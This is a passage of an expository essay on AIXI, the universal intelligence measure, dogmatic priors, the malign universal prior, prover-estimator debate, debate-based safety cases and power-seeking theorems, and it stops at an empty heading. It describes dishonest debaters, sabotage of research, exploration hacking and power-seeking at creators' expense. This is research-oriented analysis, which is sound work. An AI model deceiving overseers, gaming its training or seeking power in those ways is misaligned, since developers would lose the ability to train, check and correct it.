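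### From programs to actions

On each turn, AIXI chooses an action, then receives an observation and a numerical reward from its environment. It isn't told how the environment works, so it treats every program that could produce its observations and rewards as a hypothesis.

Each program needs a weight before any evidence comes in. Ray Solomonoff's 1964 method gives a program of ℓ bits the weight 2^(−ℓ), so each extra bit halves the weight. This is a version of Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations.

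Suppose an agent can pull one of two levers each turn, and only three programs matter. It pulls the left lever three times and gets a reward of 1 each time.

| Program | Length | Starting weight | Probability after three turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| The left lever always pays 1 and the right pays 0 | 3 bits | 1/8 | 94% |
| The left lever pays on odd turns, the right on even turns | 4 bits | 1/16 | 0% |
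| The left lever pays for three turns, the right from then on | 7 bits | 1/128 | 6% |

The second program predicted no reward on turn 2, so the agent drops it. The other two fit everything so far and keep their ratio of 16 to 1. On the fourth turn, the left lever has an expected reward of 0.94 and the right lever 0.06. If this is the last turn, the agent pulls the left lever. If there are more turns to come, it also considers what it would learn from each action.

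AIXI does the same with all programs at once. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) gives the rule in a single line, which we can write as

aₖ = argmax(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q))

The letters a, o and r stand for actions, observations and rewards, k is the current turn, and m is the last turn whose reward the agent counts. U is a *universal machine*, a computer that can run any program, and ℓ(q) is the length of program q in bits. The last sum runs over every program q for which U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ. These are the programs that, given all the actions, output the observations and rewards AIXI has received so far, followed by one possible sequence of future ones.

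The square brackets contain the total reward in that future. Each earlier Σ sums over the environment's possible responses on one turn, and each max picks the best action for the turn. The argmax returns the best action instead of its value. The formula omits the constant that would turn the weights into probabilities because that constant is the same for every action.

Other versions of AIXI have no last turn and discount later rewards so that the total reward stays finite. They also allow environments that behave randomly. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) defines AIXI more compactly as the optimal policy in a weighted mixture of environments, where a policy is a rule that gives an action for every possible history.

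### A score for every agent

Legg and Hutter used the same weights to define a measure of intelligence in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). The score of a policy π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) × V(π, ν)

The sum runs over all computable environments ν. V(π, ν) is the expected total reward of π in ν, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and K(ν) is the length of the shortest program for ν on the machine U. AIXI is defined to maximize this weighted average, so it has the highest possible score.

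The weights heavily favour very simple environments. If the shortest program for a world like ours were 1,000 bits long, its weight would be about 10⁻³⁰¹, so an agent could fail completely in our world and lose almost nothing from its score. This bias matters less once an agent has data, because observations eliminate the simpler programs that don't fit. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Legg and Hutter's use of Occam's razor to justify the measure. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, point out that the score is computable only asymptotically, which makes it hard to turn into a test.

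### Bounding superintelligence from above

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, use AIXI in *From AGI to ASI* (2026) to study what might come after human-level AI. Most of them work at Google DeepMind. They define artificial superintelligence (ASI) as, at a minimum, a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working for ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology.

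Researchers can approach ASI from below by extrapolating from today's systems, but ASI may turn out to be very different from them. Genewein and colleagues also approach it from above, using AIXI as the "formal asymptotic limit of machine intelligence".

AIXI is an upper bound only on weighted average performance over all computable environments. In a single environment, another agent can do better, for example by starting with knowledge that AIXI has to learn. Genewein and colleagues accept this and add that a specialized method, such as a large neural network, may beat AIXI on particular benchmarks. AIXI is guaranteed to overtake such a method only once the set of tasks is broad enough. AIXI is therefore not an upper bound on how well a machine could do at a particular task in our world.

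They compare the theory of AIXI to thermodynamics, which does not immediately provide a recipe for building a modern combustion engine. The comparison is fair about how little AIXI helps engineers. But Carnot's formula gives a maximum efficiency for each engine, which engineers can compare with the efficiency they measure. Nobody can calculate AIXI's score, and even if they could, it would not be a maximum for each separate task.

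Genewein and colleagues also list limits that would apply to any ASI:

| Kind of limit | Example |
|---|---|
| Fundamental physics | No signal travels faster than light, and erasing information takes energy |
| Real time | Some experiments are too complex to simulate, so they take as long as they take |
| Physical manipulation | Building things takes time and energy, and some arrangements of matter are impossible |
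| Ignorance | Measurements have finite precision |
| Complexity theory | Some problems may take impractically many steps in the worst case |
| Logic | No program can work out, for every program, whether it will ever stop |

AIXI has to learn from imperfect observations, but its definition ignores every limit on computation, so it is a loose bound on machines that have to obey those limits. Genewein and colleagues say the list does not settle whether an ASI could do particular things, such as "curing" ageing.

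They also concede that a significant gap remains between AIXI theory and current practice, and that the theory has not been the main driver of modern AI. Some algorithms approximate AIXI from below and are guaranteed to improve with more computing power, but they are impractical. The brute-force versions need very rapidly increasing computing power for steady gains.

Genewein and colleagues suggest that training a large model to predict text from the internet may roughly approximate Solomonoff's way of predicting, and that adding search and planning would supply the other half of AIXI. They describe these arguments as neither complete nor conclusive. If the arguments are right, current systems could be on a path towards AIXI, but the arguments do not show how far along it they are.

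### An agent that no computer can run

AIXI is a limit system, so anyone who argues from it has to show that computable agents resemble it. They can resemble it in score. Leike and Hutter (2015) prove in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that for any margin, however small, some computable agent scores within that margin of AIXI. Their agent looks up AIXI's actions for the first k turns in a table and can then act arbitrarily, because discounting makes the later rewards negligible.

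Suppose each reward counts for 1 per cent less than the one before, and we want the table's score to be within 0.01 of AIXI's. The table then has to cover 459 turns. Even if the environment has only two possible responses per turn, the table needs about 10¹³⁸ entries, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

There is also no general method for filling in the table. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) proves that finding even a nearly optimal policy is undecidable, meaning that no program can always do it. A program can keep revising its answer until it settles on a nearly optimal action, but in general nobody can tell when it has settled. No program can do even this for AIXI's exact choices. The result about scores is therefore like a limit with no usable threshold past which the terms are known to be close to it.

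### Putting the agent in its world

Every real agent is part of the world it acts in. A robot can damage its own computer, and people can predict what it will do. In AIXI's formula, the actions come from outside the program q, so AIXI does not model itself as part of the environment.

AIXI also cannot consider an environment that contains another AIXI, because all of its hypotheses are computable and such an environment is not. The proof that AIXI's predictions become accurate requires AIXI to assign the true environment a positive weight, a condition called a *grain of truth*. When two AIXIs meet, neither meets this condition, so the proof does not apply.

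Adding the missing hypotheses one at a time does not help. Suppose we give agent A a hypothesis that correctly describes agent B. A's beliefs change, so its best policy may change too, possibly to one that B's hypotheses don't include. If we add that policy to B's hypotheses, B's best policy may change in turn, and so on. We would need a set of hypotheses that already contains the best policies for agents that use it.

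*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) constructs such sets. Its agents have hypotheses about whole universes that include the agent, and they predict their own actions as well as their observations. One construction uses a *reflective oracle*, an imaginary device from earlier research that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult the oracle.

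This could lead to paradox. A program might ask the oracle whether the program itself will output 1 with probability above one half, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. The oracle avoids the paradox by answering at random when the probability is exactly one half. If it answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 half the time, so the answers are consistent.

Meulemans and colleagues also construct their own oracle, which answers questions about the agents' shared prediction model. It stays closer to Solomonoff's method, but the agents must all start with the same prior and can plan only a limited number of steps ahead.

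The repair can change how an ideal agent behaves. For example, two copies of an agent might play a prisoner's dilemma in which each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. An agent that treats the other's choice as independent of its own always expects more from defecting. The agents of Meulemans and colleagues instead treat their own choice as evidence about what similar agents will do. If such an agent thinks its copy will make the same choice with probability p, it expects 3p points from cooperating and p + 5(1 − p) from defecting, so it cooperates when p is above 5/7.

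Two definitions of an ideal agent can therefore lead to opposite predictions about the same game. There is more than one candidate for the limit system, as there is for fluids of zero viscosity.

Meulemans and colleagues acknowledge that their agents are still incomputable and must all use the same oracle. Any practical approximation would probably lose the grain of truth, and they leave open how many of the benefits would remain.

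### Why the universal machine matters

The length of a program depends on the machine U that runs it. Any universal machine can run another's programs using an interpreter of fixed length. If the interpreter is c bits long, switching machines makes no program more than c bits longer. Genewein and colleagues note that researchers often consider the choice of machine irrelevant in the limit for this reason, but that the choice may matter in practice. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, an earlier account of the theory, describes the model as "(slightly)" dependent on the machine.

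For prediction, this reasoning is sound in the limit. When a program generates a sequence without randomness, the number of wrong predictions is at most a fixed multiple of the program's length. Changing the machine therefore adds at most a fixed number of errors, which is negligible over a long enough sequence but can matter a great deal over a short one. A 1,000-bit interpreter can change the starting weight of a hypothesis by a factor of 10³⁰¹. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) describes the error bounds for any particular sequence as "finite but arbitrarily large".

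For an agent that acts, the choice of universal Turing machine can matter forever. Leike and Hutter show this with a *dogmatic prior*. Suppose the agent predicts a sequence of bits and gets a reward of 1 for each correct prediction. Consider a bad policy that gets only every third bit right, and an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows this policy but gives no reward ever again once the agent departs from it.

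Leike and Hutter construct a universal machine that gives this punishing environment a probability of 1/(1 + ε), where ε is a small number we choose, and leaves ε/(1 + ε) for the ordinary mixture of environments. With ε = 0.01, the punishing environment has a probability of about 99 per cent. Rewards can't exceed 1, so AIXI expects at most 0.0099 from departing from the policy, compared with about 0.33 from following it. It therefore keeps following the bad policy, although random guessing would get half the bits right. More data doesn't help, because the two hypotheses make identical predictions as long as AIXI follows the policy.

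Requiring a short interpreter for the original machine's programs would not exclude such machines, since with ε = 0.01 this machine needs only 7 extra bits to run them. The interpreter that lets the original machine run this machine's programs is longer, because it has to contain the policy, but any rule about interpreter length also requires someone to choose a reference machine.

The Legg–Hutter score has the same problem. Leike and Hutter prove that AIXI built with one machine can score close to zero when the score is defined with another, and that for some choice of machine, an agent that does nothing has almost the highest possible score. They conclude that AIXI is a "relative theory". *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives a prior that prevents AIXItl, a computable variant of AIXI, from taking any action.

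These results weaken some predictions about advanced AI. For example, *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) holds that AIXI would arguably seek power, even at its creators' expense, whatever rewards they gave it. But with a suitable dogmatic prior, AIXI would stick to a harmless routine as long as it expected the routine to yield more than a small amount of reward. The prediction therefore depends on assumptions about the agent's prior as well as its drive for reward.

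Genewein and colleagues suggest that training on a lot of data from interesting sources may remedy dogmatic priors. Data about what happened when others tried an action could help with biases that an agent's own experience never tests. Leike and Hutter's theorems show that an agent can be ideal in AIXI's sense and still have such biases, but they do not show that real systems have them.

### The price of trying everything

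A dogmatic prior can trap AIXI because AIXI explores only when it expects exploring to increase its reward. Other researchers have looked for agents that eventually do well in any environment. An agent is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if, in every computable environment, the gap between the future reward it can expect and the best it could get from its current position tends to zero with probability one. It is *weakly asymptotically optimal* if the average of this gap over time tends to zero. Because the comparison starts from the agent's current position, an agent in an inescapable trap counts as optimal if it does as well as any agent could there.

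AIXI does not meet either standard. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) illustrate why in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, using a simplified agent with two actions. The safe action always gives a reward of 0.5. The risky action gives a reward of 0 at first, which may switch to 1 at some unknown time. The agent starts with a 50 per cent probability that the switch never happens, and it discounts rewards by 10 per cent a turn.

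The risky action is worth trying at the start, because there is a 25 per cent chance that it already gives a reward. The agent expects a discounted average reward of 0.59 per turn if it tries the action once, and 0.5 if it always plays safe. But if it tries the risky action at turn 100 and gets nothing, the probability that the action will never give a reward rises to 99 per cent. The agent then expects at most 0.46 from another attempt, so it never tries again. If the risky action starts to give a reward at turn 1,000, the agent will get half the reward it could have from then on.

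An asymptotically optimal agent has to keep trying. Cohen and colleagues prove that this has a serious cost under two assumptions:

- The agent is strongly asymptotically optimal in every environment whose probabilities a computer can calculate to any accuracy. Rewards lie between 0 and 1.
- In the true environment, the agent's expected future reward does not come arbitrarily close to the maximum of 1. They call this the No Heaven Assumption. It allows the agent to receive the maximum reward infinitely often, but not almost all the time.

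Under these assumptions, every event either happens or becomes inaccessible, with probability one. An event stays accessible if the agent keeps encountering some recognizable situation where following a computable plan for a fixed number of turns would bring the event about with at least some fixed probability. If the agent's own destruction becomes inaccessible, Cohen and colleagues call the agent incapacitated, because an agent in the real world that has no way to destroy itself has lost many of its options.

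To see why, suppose the agent has tried a dangerous plan n times and never tries it again. Some computable environment behaves exactly like the true one until the next attempt, then gives the maximum reward forever. The agent would miss this reward, so it would not be optimal in that environment. It therefore has to try the plan infinitely often. If each attempt has at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 10,000 attempts is at most 0.005 per cent, and its chance of surviving infinitely many is zero.

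The second assumption is needed because an agent that already receives almost the maximum reward has nothing to gain from trying anything else. The conclusion is slightly weaker for weakly asymptotically optimal agents. The event either happens or stops being *regularly* accessible, so chances to cause it may keep arising, but not in a fixed share of all turns.

The theorem does not give a date, and an agent could space out its dangerous attempts so widely that the first thousand took longer than the age of the universe. Developers also do not need a guarantee that covers every computable environment. Cohen and colleagues think it reasonable for AIXI to stop exploring when the risk seems too great, and they propose a more modest goal. Their agent, Mentee, leaves exploration to a mentor, such as a human expert, so its exploration is only as safe as the mentor. In the limit, Mentee does at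 least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it hands over control on a given turn tends to zero.

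## What unlimited computing power can and cannot show

AIXI is what Yudkowsky calls an unbounded solution, a procedure that would solve a problem if computing power were unlimited. *Unbounded analysis* means looking for such a solution first, then asking how to approximate it on a real computer.

### Perfect chess

Yudkowsky's main example is a scheme for perfect chess that the mathematician Claude Shannon published in 1950. The program follows every legal sequence of moves to the end of the game and marks each final position as a win, a draw or a loss. It then works backwards, assuming that each player always picks their best move. The search is finite because a game ends in a draw after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. But with about 30 legal moves per turn, a game of 40 moves a side can be played in roughly 10¹¹⁸ ways, so nobody can run the program.

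Shannon also described how a real machine could play, by looking a few moves ahead and scoring the resulting positions, for example by counting pieces. It took another 47 years and several new ideas before IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. One was *alpha-beta pruning*, in which the program stops examining a move once it finds a reply that makes the move worse than an alternative it has already found. With 30 possible moves at each of eight turns, there are about 656 billion sequences, and in the best case pruning leaves only about 1.6 million to check.

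Yudkowsky contrasts Shannon with Edgar Allan Poe, who wrote in 1836 about the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine. Poe rightly concluded that a person was hiding inside it. But he also argued that no machine could play chess, because a position does not determine the next move the way one step of a calculation determines the next. Shannon's scheme refutes this, even though no computer can carry it out. In Yudkowsky's view, someone who cannot solve a problem even with unlimited computing power is confused about what the problem is.

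The scheme is a poor guide to how real programs play. It never makes a mistake, while Deep Blue lost the first game of its match against Kasparov.

Yudkowsky lists other pitfalls. Errors are more likely to go unnoticed in a program that can't be run, because nobody can test it. A theorist may also assume away the hard part of a problem. Suppose an agent has to decide whether to build a successor as capable as itself. If the theorist lets the agent simulate the successor exactly, the decision becomes easy, but the agent then has to be larger than its successor. Or the theorist may name the hard part without saying how to compute it, for example by adding a term for "all effects of the agent's actions on its own hardware". Yudkowsky thinks a paper that was very easy to write may have one of these faults.

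### Removing a constraint

Researchers can also imagine having unlimited computing power to help them decide which problems to work on. Wentworth (2020), in *Infinite Data/Compute Arguments in Alignment*, compares choosing problems to planning a drive across the United States. Petrol stations are everywhere, so most drivers ignore them when choosing a route, but someone in an electric car may have to plan around charging points. Computing power and data are growing quickly, so Wentworth treats them like petrol stations and considers the hard parts of AI safety to be those that would remain with unlimited amounts of both.

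In a comment on the essay, Wentworth calls this strategy *problem relaxation*. Let S(c) be the set of solutions that need at most c units of computing power. Lifting the limit does not take any of these solutions away, so

S(c) ⊆ S(∞)

If S(∞) is empty, then S(c) is empty for every finite amount of computing power c, so we don't need to know the rate of convergence. But researchers rarely prove that S(∞) is empty. They only fail to find anything in it, which is why Wentworth calls this kind of problem a good candidate for a hard problem.

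The reverse inference fails. S(∞) contains a program for perfect chess, but that does not put one within reach of any real computer.

The logic also requires the extra resources to be optional. An attacker using real computers cannot find a 256-bit secret key by guessing. But if both sides get unlimited computing power, an attacker who can check guesses will find a key of any length. Removing the limit makes the defender's problem harder because it strengthens the attacker too.

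In AI safety, researchers given unlimited computing power to check an AI system's plans can ignore any they don't need. But if the system gets unlimited computing power too, the researchers have to control a much more capable system. A method that fails on that system might still work on every system anyone builds.

Wentworth's version avoids this difficulty as long as the designer is free to build a weaker system. But Wentworth also recommends asking what would go wrong if an AI modelled the world using approximations of Solomonoff's method, which AIXI uses to weigh hypotheses. The AI in this question makes predictions in one particular way, so unless other methods would fail too, its failure doesn't show that the problem is hard.

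Another commenter, Donald Hobson, gives a more modest reason to start with unlimited computing power. Good finite algorithms often approach some simple infinite one, and the infinite one is usually easier to find. Someone who finds it can then look for finite approximations.

### The malign universal prior

The AI researcher John Maxwell raised a related objection to Wentworth's essay. Some failures don't occur with existing algorithms but might occur with unlimited data and computing power. Maxwell asked whether scaling up any algorithm would inevitably lead to such a failure, or whether the failure is specific to one infinite algorithm. His example was the *malign universal prior*, Paul Christiano's 2016 argument about the starting weights in Solomonoff's method.

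In *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Mark Xu gives the example of predicting what a person will type next. Solomonoff's weights favour short programs, however long they take to run. A program that simulates a whole universe from simple laws may therefore get more weight than one that describes a single person and their surroundings. Intelligent beings might evolve in some of these simulated universes and work out that people elsewhere rely on Solomonoff's method. They could simulate those people and make correct predictions until an important decision came up, then make a false prediction that served their own aims.

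Xu guesses that it takes between 10 and 1,000 bytes to specify a universe that produces such beings. A program that predicts the person by way of that universe could then be shorter than any program that does so directly. If it were only 10 bits shorter, it would have 1,024 times the weight.

Wentworth agreed with Maxwell that one algorithm's failure with unlimited computing power does not make a problem hard. If designers can avoid the failure by not using Solomonoff's method, the problem is easy even with unlimited computing power.

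People also disagree about whether the argument applies to anything a computer could run. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, points out that beings inside a computer program cannot run Solomonoff's method exactly, so they would have to reason about an approximation. People who need answers in a reasonable time would choose an approximation that favours fast programs. Suppose it divides each program's weight by the number of steps the program takes. Before that division, a program that is 100 bits shorter than its rival has about 10³⁰ times the rival's weight. But if the shorter program has to simulate a universe and takes 10⁴⁰ times as many steps, it ends up with about a ten-billionth of its rival's weight.

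In the discussion, nostalgebraist asked whether this limit is regular or singular, and compared it to the boundary layer in a fluid. In the idealized version, the beings predict exactly the method that is predicting them. With approximations, each simulated universe contains a rougher version of the method than the universe simulating it, and nobody has shown what, if anything, that series approaches. Nostalgebraist therefore thinks the limit is singular. Another participant expects it to be regular, because some chess programs play well even though they treat moves deep in the search as random. Neither had a formal model that could settle the question.

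Cole Wyeth used to reject Christiano's malign prior argument but now finds no obvious logical flaw in it (*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, 2025). Wyeth still guesses that the prior is probably not malign "in practice" and leaves open whether the argument applies to approximations.

### Guarantees in the limit

Wentworth argues that if an approach fails even with unlimited computing power, the problem will be hard to solve with limited power. The alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, has tried to use success in the limit to show that a method will work in real systems. It looks for *asymptotic guarantees*, which are proofs that a training process will produce a system with some desired property if it has enough human data, training time and network capacity. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, and others from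 the team have since founded an organisation to continue this kind of work, which they describe in *Resolution (fka Sequent)*.

They started with honesty, and their main method is *debate*, which Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018. Two AI systems argue in front of a human judge and narrow their dispute until the judge can settle it. For example, if one system writes a large program, the other might claim that a certain function returns the wrong value. They might end up disagreeing only on which version of a software library is installed, and the judge can check that without reading the program. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proved that if the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, a judge with little time can settle problems far too hard to solve alone.

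Real debaters have limited computing power, which creates a problem that the AI researcher Beth Barnes described in 2020 after experiments with human debaters. Suppose x is the product of two very large primes, and a dishonest debater claims that x is prime. The debater divides the possible factors up to √x into ten ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. A quick test shows both debaters that x is not prime, so one of the ten claims must be false. But they would have to factor x to find out which one, and that is impractical. The honest debater has to choose a range to challenge and will usually choose wrongly.

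This is an *obfuscated argument*, one with a flaw that neither debater can find. A debater with unlimited computing power would factor x, so the problem does not appear in the 2018 proof.

### Prover and estimator

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, change the rules so that nobody has to find the flaw. A revision in July 2026 corrected an error in their main theorem. The debate has four steps:

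1. The prover answers a question and divides the argument for the answer into subclaims.
2. The estimator gives the probability that each subclaim is true.
3. The prover picks a subclaim and says whether its probability is too high, too low or about right.
4. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim, until a human judges a claim directly.

The prover gains if the estimator's probabilities are wrong in the direction the prover named, and loses if they are wrong in the other. In the example of the ten ranges, the estimator can give each range a 90 per cent chance of containing no factor. Suppose the prover picks a range at random and says that 90 per cent is too low. The prover gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so the average gain is zero.

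This defence also works against some honest arguments. Even if x is prime, an estimator that assigns a small probability of error to the claim about each range can assign a large one to the conclusion. The theorem therefore guarantees a reward only for *stable* arguments. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε.

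For example, suppose two thirds of studies find that a drug works, and we conclude that most studies do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn that conclusion, so ρ is 4. A proof with 1,000 steps that must all be correct has a ρ of 1,000.

Let d be the number of times the debaters divide a claim, and P the share of questions that the prover answers correctly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two bounds on the prover's average reward:

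- An honest prover with a stable argument, who can answer every subclaim, gets at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever the estimator does.
- For every prover, there is an estimator that keeps the reward to at most P/ρ^(d+1) + η, where η is a margin that a larger estimator can make smaller.

The second bound does not require stability, so an honest prover may lose its reward if its argument is unstable, but instability does not help a dishonest prover.

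It follows that if the prover settles on a strategy knowing that the estimator will respond as well as it can, the prover does best by being right on nearly all questions. At any approximate equilibrium of this kind, the prover's answers are correct with a probability above 1 − 5ε. The theorem requires the honest argument to be stable, and every subclaim to be answerable, on all but a fraction ε/ρ^(d+1) of questions. Training must also bring both players' rewards to within that same amount of the best they could get. With ρ = 4 and ε = 0.01, which guarantees that more than 95 per cent of answers are correct, the conditions are:

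| Divisions (d) | Honest prover's guaranteed reward | Largest allowed share of exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.016 | 1 in 6,400 |
| 5 | 0.00024 | 1 in 409,600 |
| 10 | 0.00000024 | 1 in 419 million |

Weaker conditions than these might also be sufficient. But for a long debate, the theorem as it stands requires far more precision in training than it guarantees in the answers.

The estimator's size is also a problem. If the prover divides each claim into q subclaims and the question is n bits long, the bound on the number of operations is proportional to

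q × 2^(3q) × n × d²/η²

Many of these operations may involve consulting the prover. With q = 10, d = 5 and the η that the equilibrium result uses, the bound is about 4.5 × 10²² operations for each bit of the question, not counting the constant. It may be very loose, as Bernoulli's was for coin tosses. The proof constructs the estimator by a kind of training that needs the correct answers at every step, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody could run this training.

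The theorem also doesn't cover a prover that knows much more than the estimator. In the discussion of Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Irving says the prover and estimator should be the same model or similar ones, because a much stronger prover could make arguments the estimator cannot defend against. Barnes praises the technical work there but doesn't think the protocol solves the original examples of obfuscated arguments. Barnes wanted a way to tell honest arguments from obfuscated ones even when the honest argument is unstable.

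### From the theorem to a trained model

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) considers an AI system that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research. Before relying on debate, according to the paper, the developer would have to show that training has reached an approximate equilibrium, that the system rarely makes mistakes at that equilibrium, that its error rate stays low in use, and that the remaining errors cannot cause serious harm.

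The debate theorem mainly supports the claim that mistakes are rare at equilibrium. Even this conclusion requires human judges who are not systematically wrong about the final claims, since a debater could learn to exploit their biases.

The claim that training reaches an equilibrium has much less support. Efficient methods exist for games small enough to write out as a table, but a debate between neural networks is too large for that. A model might also avoid trying certain strategies so that training never reinforces them, which researchers call *exploration hacking*. Buhl and colleagues did not know how to rule this out and called it a major gap. They concluded that nobody could yet make a strong safety argument based on debate. UK AISI's list of open problems includes finding a debate protocol that provably prevents exploration hacking, and one in which the estimator can block questions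 that exploit human bias.

*When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) reports the first full training test of prover-estimator debate. The experiments used language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, multiple-choice questions about long passages, and larger models in place of the human judge. In the main experiment, which used the smallest model, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60 per cent with no clear upward trend. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its behaviour hardly changed during training. Many of its subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support.

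Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the game's incentives and how models learn, and deny that scale alone explains it. Their experiments cannot establish this, because the models were small, the debates were short and the prover barely learned. The experiments also did not test obfuscated arguments. Guan and Hou say the results do not refute the theory, but the results do show that a reward with the right equilibrium is not enough to make a small model find that equilibrium.

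Even a model at equilibrium would make some mistakes. An error rate of 1 per cent over 10,000 actions allows 100 errors, and a system with harmful goals could make them where they would do the most damage. Buhl and colleagues therefore assume that every error is as harmful as it could be. They restrict their argument to settings where a few bad actions cannot do much damage and where developers keep training the system while it is in use.

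## Unlimited foresight and unlimited selection

People reasoning about advanced AI also take quantities other than computing power to infinity. Some imagine agents that care about an ever more distant future, and others imagine a selection process that picks ever more extreme winners. Simple examples of both have exact solutions, so we can compare the limit with the finite cases that approach it.

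### An agent that never stops

An agent with *discount factor* γ values a reward that arrives after n steps at γⁿ times its size. A reward 100 steps away counts for 37 per cent of its size if γ is 0.99, and for 99 per cent if γ is 0.9999. The agent's foresight becomes unlimited as γ tends to 1.

Suppose the agent can stop after any number of steps n and receive 1 − 1/n. Stopping after n steps is worth γⁿ(1 − 1/n). Waiting one more step multiplies this value by γn²/(n² − 1), so waiting is better as long as n is below 1/√(1 − γ).

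| γ | Best time to stop | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 10 steps | 0.814 |
| 0.9999 | 100 steps | 0.980 |
| 0.999999 | 1,000 steps | 0.998 |
| 1 | none | 0 if the agent always waits |

(In the first three rows, stopping one step later is equally good.) The value tends to 1 as γ tends to 1, but the limit is singular. When γ is exactly 1, waiting always increases the reward, so an agent that always prefers one more step never stops and gets nothing.

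Small changes to the problem remove the failure. If the offer ends after N steps, the undiscounted agent waits until then and gets 1 − 1/N. If the offer has a one-in-a-million chance of disappearing at each step, the agent behaves as though γ were 0.999999 and stops after 1,000 steps. A real agent always faces some risk of this kind, so the example gives no reason to expect very farsighted machines to wait forever.

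The philosopher John Pollock posed a similar puzzle in 1983, which Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013) quotes. EverBetter Wine improves with age forever, so when should its owner drink it? Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, credit Pollock and describe a crueller version. A man in Purgatory can spend a day in Hell to earn two days in Heaven, which is as pleasant as Hell is unpleasant. He accepts, and every evening God offers him the deal again, before he has used any of his days in Heaven. If he refuses after n days in Hell, he comes out n days ahead, but if he always accepts, he stays in Hell for eternity.

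In another of their puzzles, an apple is cut into infinitely many pieces. Eve can take as many as she likes, but if she takes infinitely many, she has to leave the Garden of Eden. She does better to take each piece, whatever else she takes, yet taking them all is a disaster. If she had finitely many options, at least one would be best, and it would include every piece that is worth taking whatever else she takes. Eve has no best option, so this reasoning fails.

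If Eve can bind herself in advance, she can commit to taking only the first million pieces. If she has no influence over her later choices, Arntzenius and colleagues hold that she is rationally required to take every piece, and that her misfortune doesn't count against standard decision theory. Meacham (2010) rejects this defence in *Binding and Its Consequences*.

Eve's commitment also has to be perfect, because one that would almost certainly hold over any realistic number of choices can still fail over infinitely many. If she has a one-in-ten-million chance of taking each later piece, independently of the others, she has about a 90 per cent chance of taking none of the next million, but she will take infinitely many over the whole sequence with probability one.

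Real agents can lack a best plan for another reason. Pollock's *Against Optimality* considers an office robot that can deliver a document to either of two offices. Delivering it to the first office is better, but delivering it to the second and then recharging the battery is better still. Adding a recharge to the first plan reverses the ranking again. Comparing only complete plans, which cover every possible situation, would avoid these reversals. But a robot that keeps track of 300 yes-or-no facts would have to plan for 2³⁰⁰ (about 10⁹⁰) situations.

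### Counting the goals that favour survival

Many writers expect advanced AI to seek power because power is useful for almost any goal, an idea called *instrumental convergence*. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves a version of this idea for agents that follow complete plans. In the paper's model, an agent moves between finitely many states, and a reward function gives each state a fixed reward. An optimal policy collects the most discounted reward possible.

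In the main example, the agent can shut down for good, enter a room on the left, or enter a room on the right. The right-hand room has two places where the agent can stay indefinitely. The left-hand room also has two places, but the agent can stay in only one and must leave the other each time it enters.

Turner and colleagues define the power of a state s as

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

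Here R(s) is the reward in s, V*(s) is the discounted reward an optimal agent collects starting from s, and the average is over a range of reward functions. If rewards are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, then as γ tends to 1 the power is 0.50 after shutdown, 0.58 in the left-hand room and 0.67 in the right-hand room. 0.50 is the expected value of one random reward, and 0.67 is the expected value of the better of two.

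These numbers depend on the range of reward functions, so the theorems instead use a count over all the ways of rearranging a reward function's rewards among the states. One action *tends to be optimal* over another if, for every reward function, it is the more likely choice in at least as many of these rearrangements as the other.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) illustrates the count with the video game Pac-Man. Suppose the game can end when a ghost kills Pac-Man or when he eats a cherry or an apple, and these three outcomes have values of 10, 5 and 0 in some order. Death is the best outcome in two of the six possible orders, and eating a fruit is best in the other four. If 99 outcomes required survival instead of two, death would be best in 1 per cent of the orders.

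The count requires a symmetry in the environment. The larger set of options must contain a copy of the smaller one, so that swapping some pairs of states turns the smaller set into part of the larger. The right-hand room contains such a copy of the left-hand room. The theorem that covers every γ requires the copy to match step by step. Turner and colleagues describe such symmetries as hard to satisfy and note that irregular randomness in an environment can break the symmetry.

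### Why foresight matters

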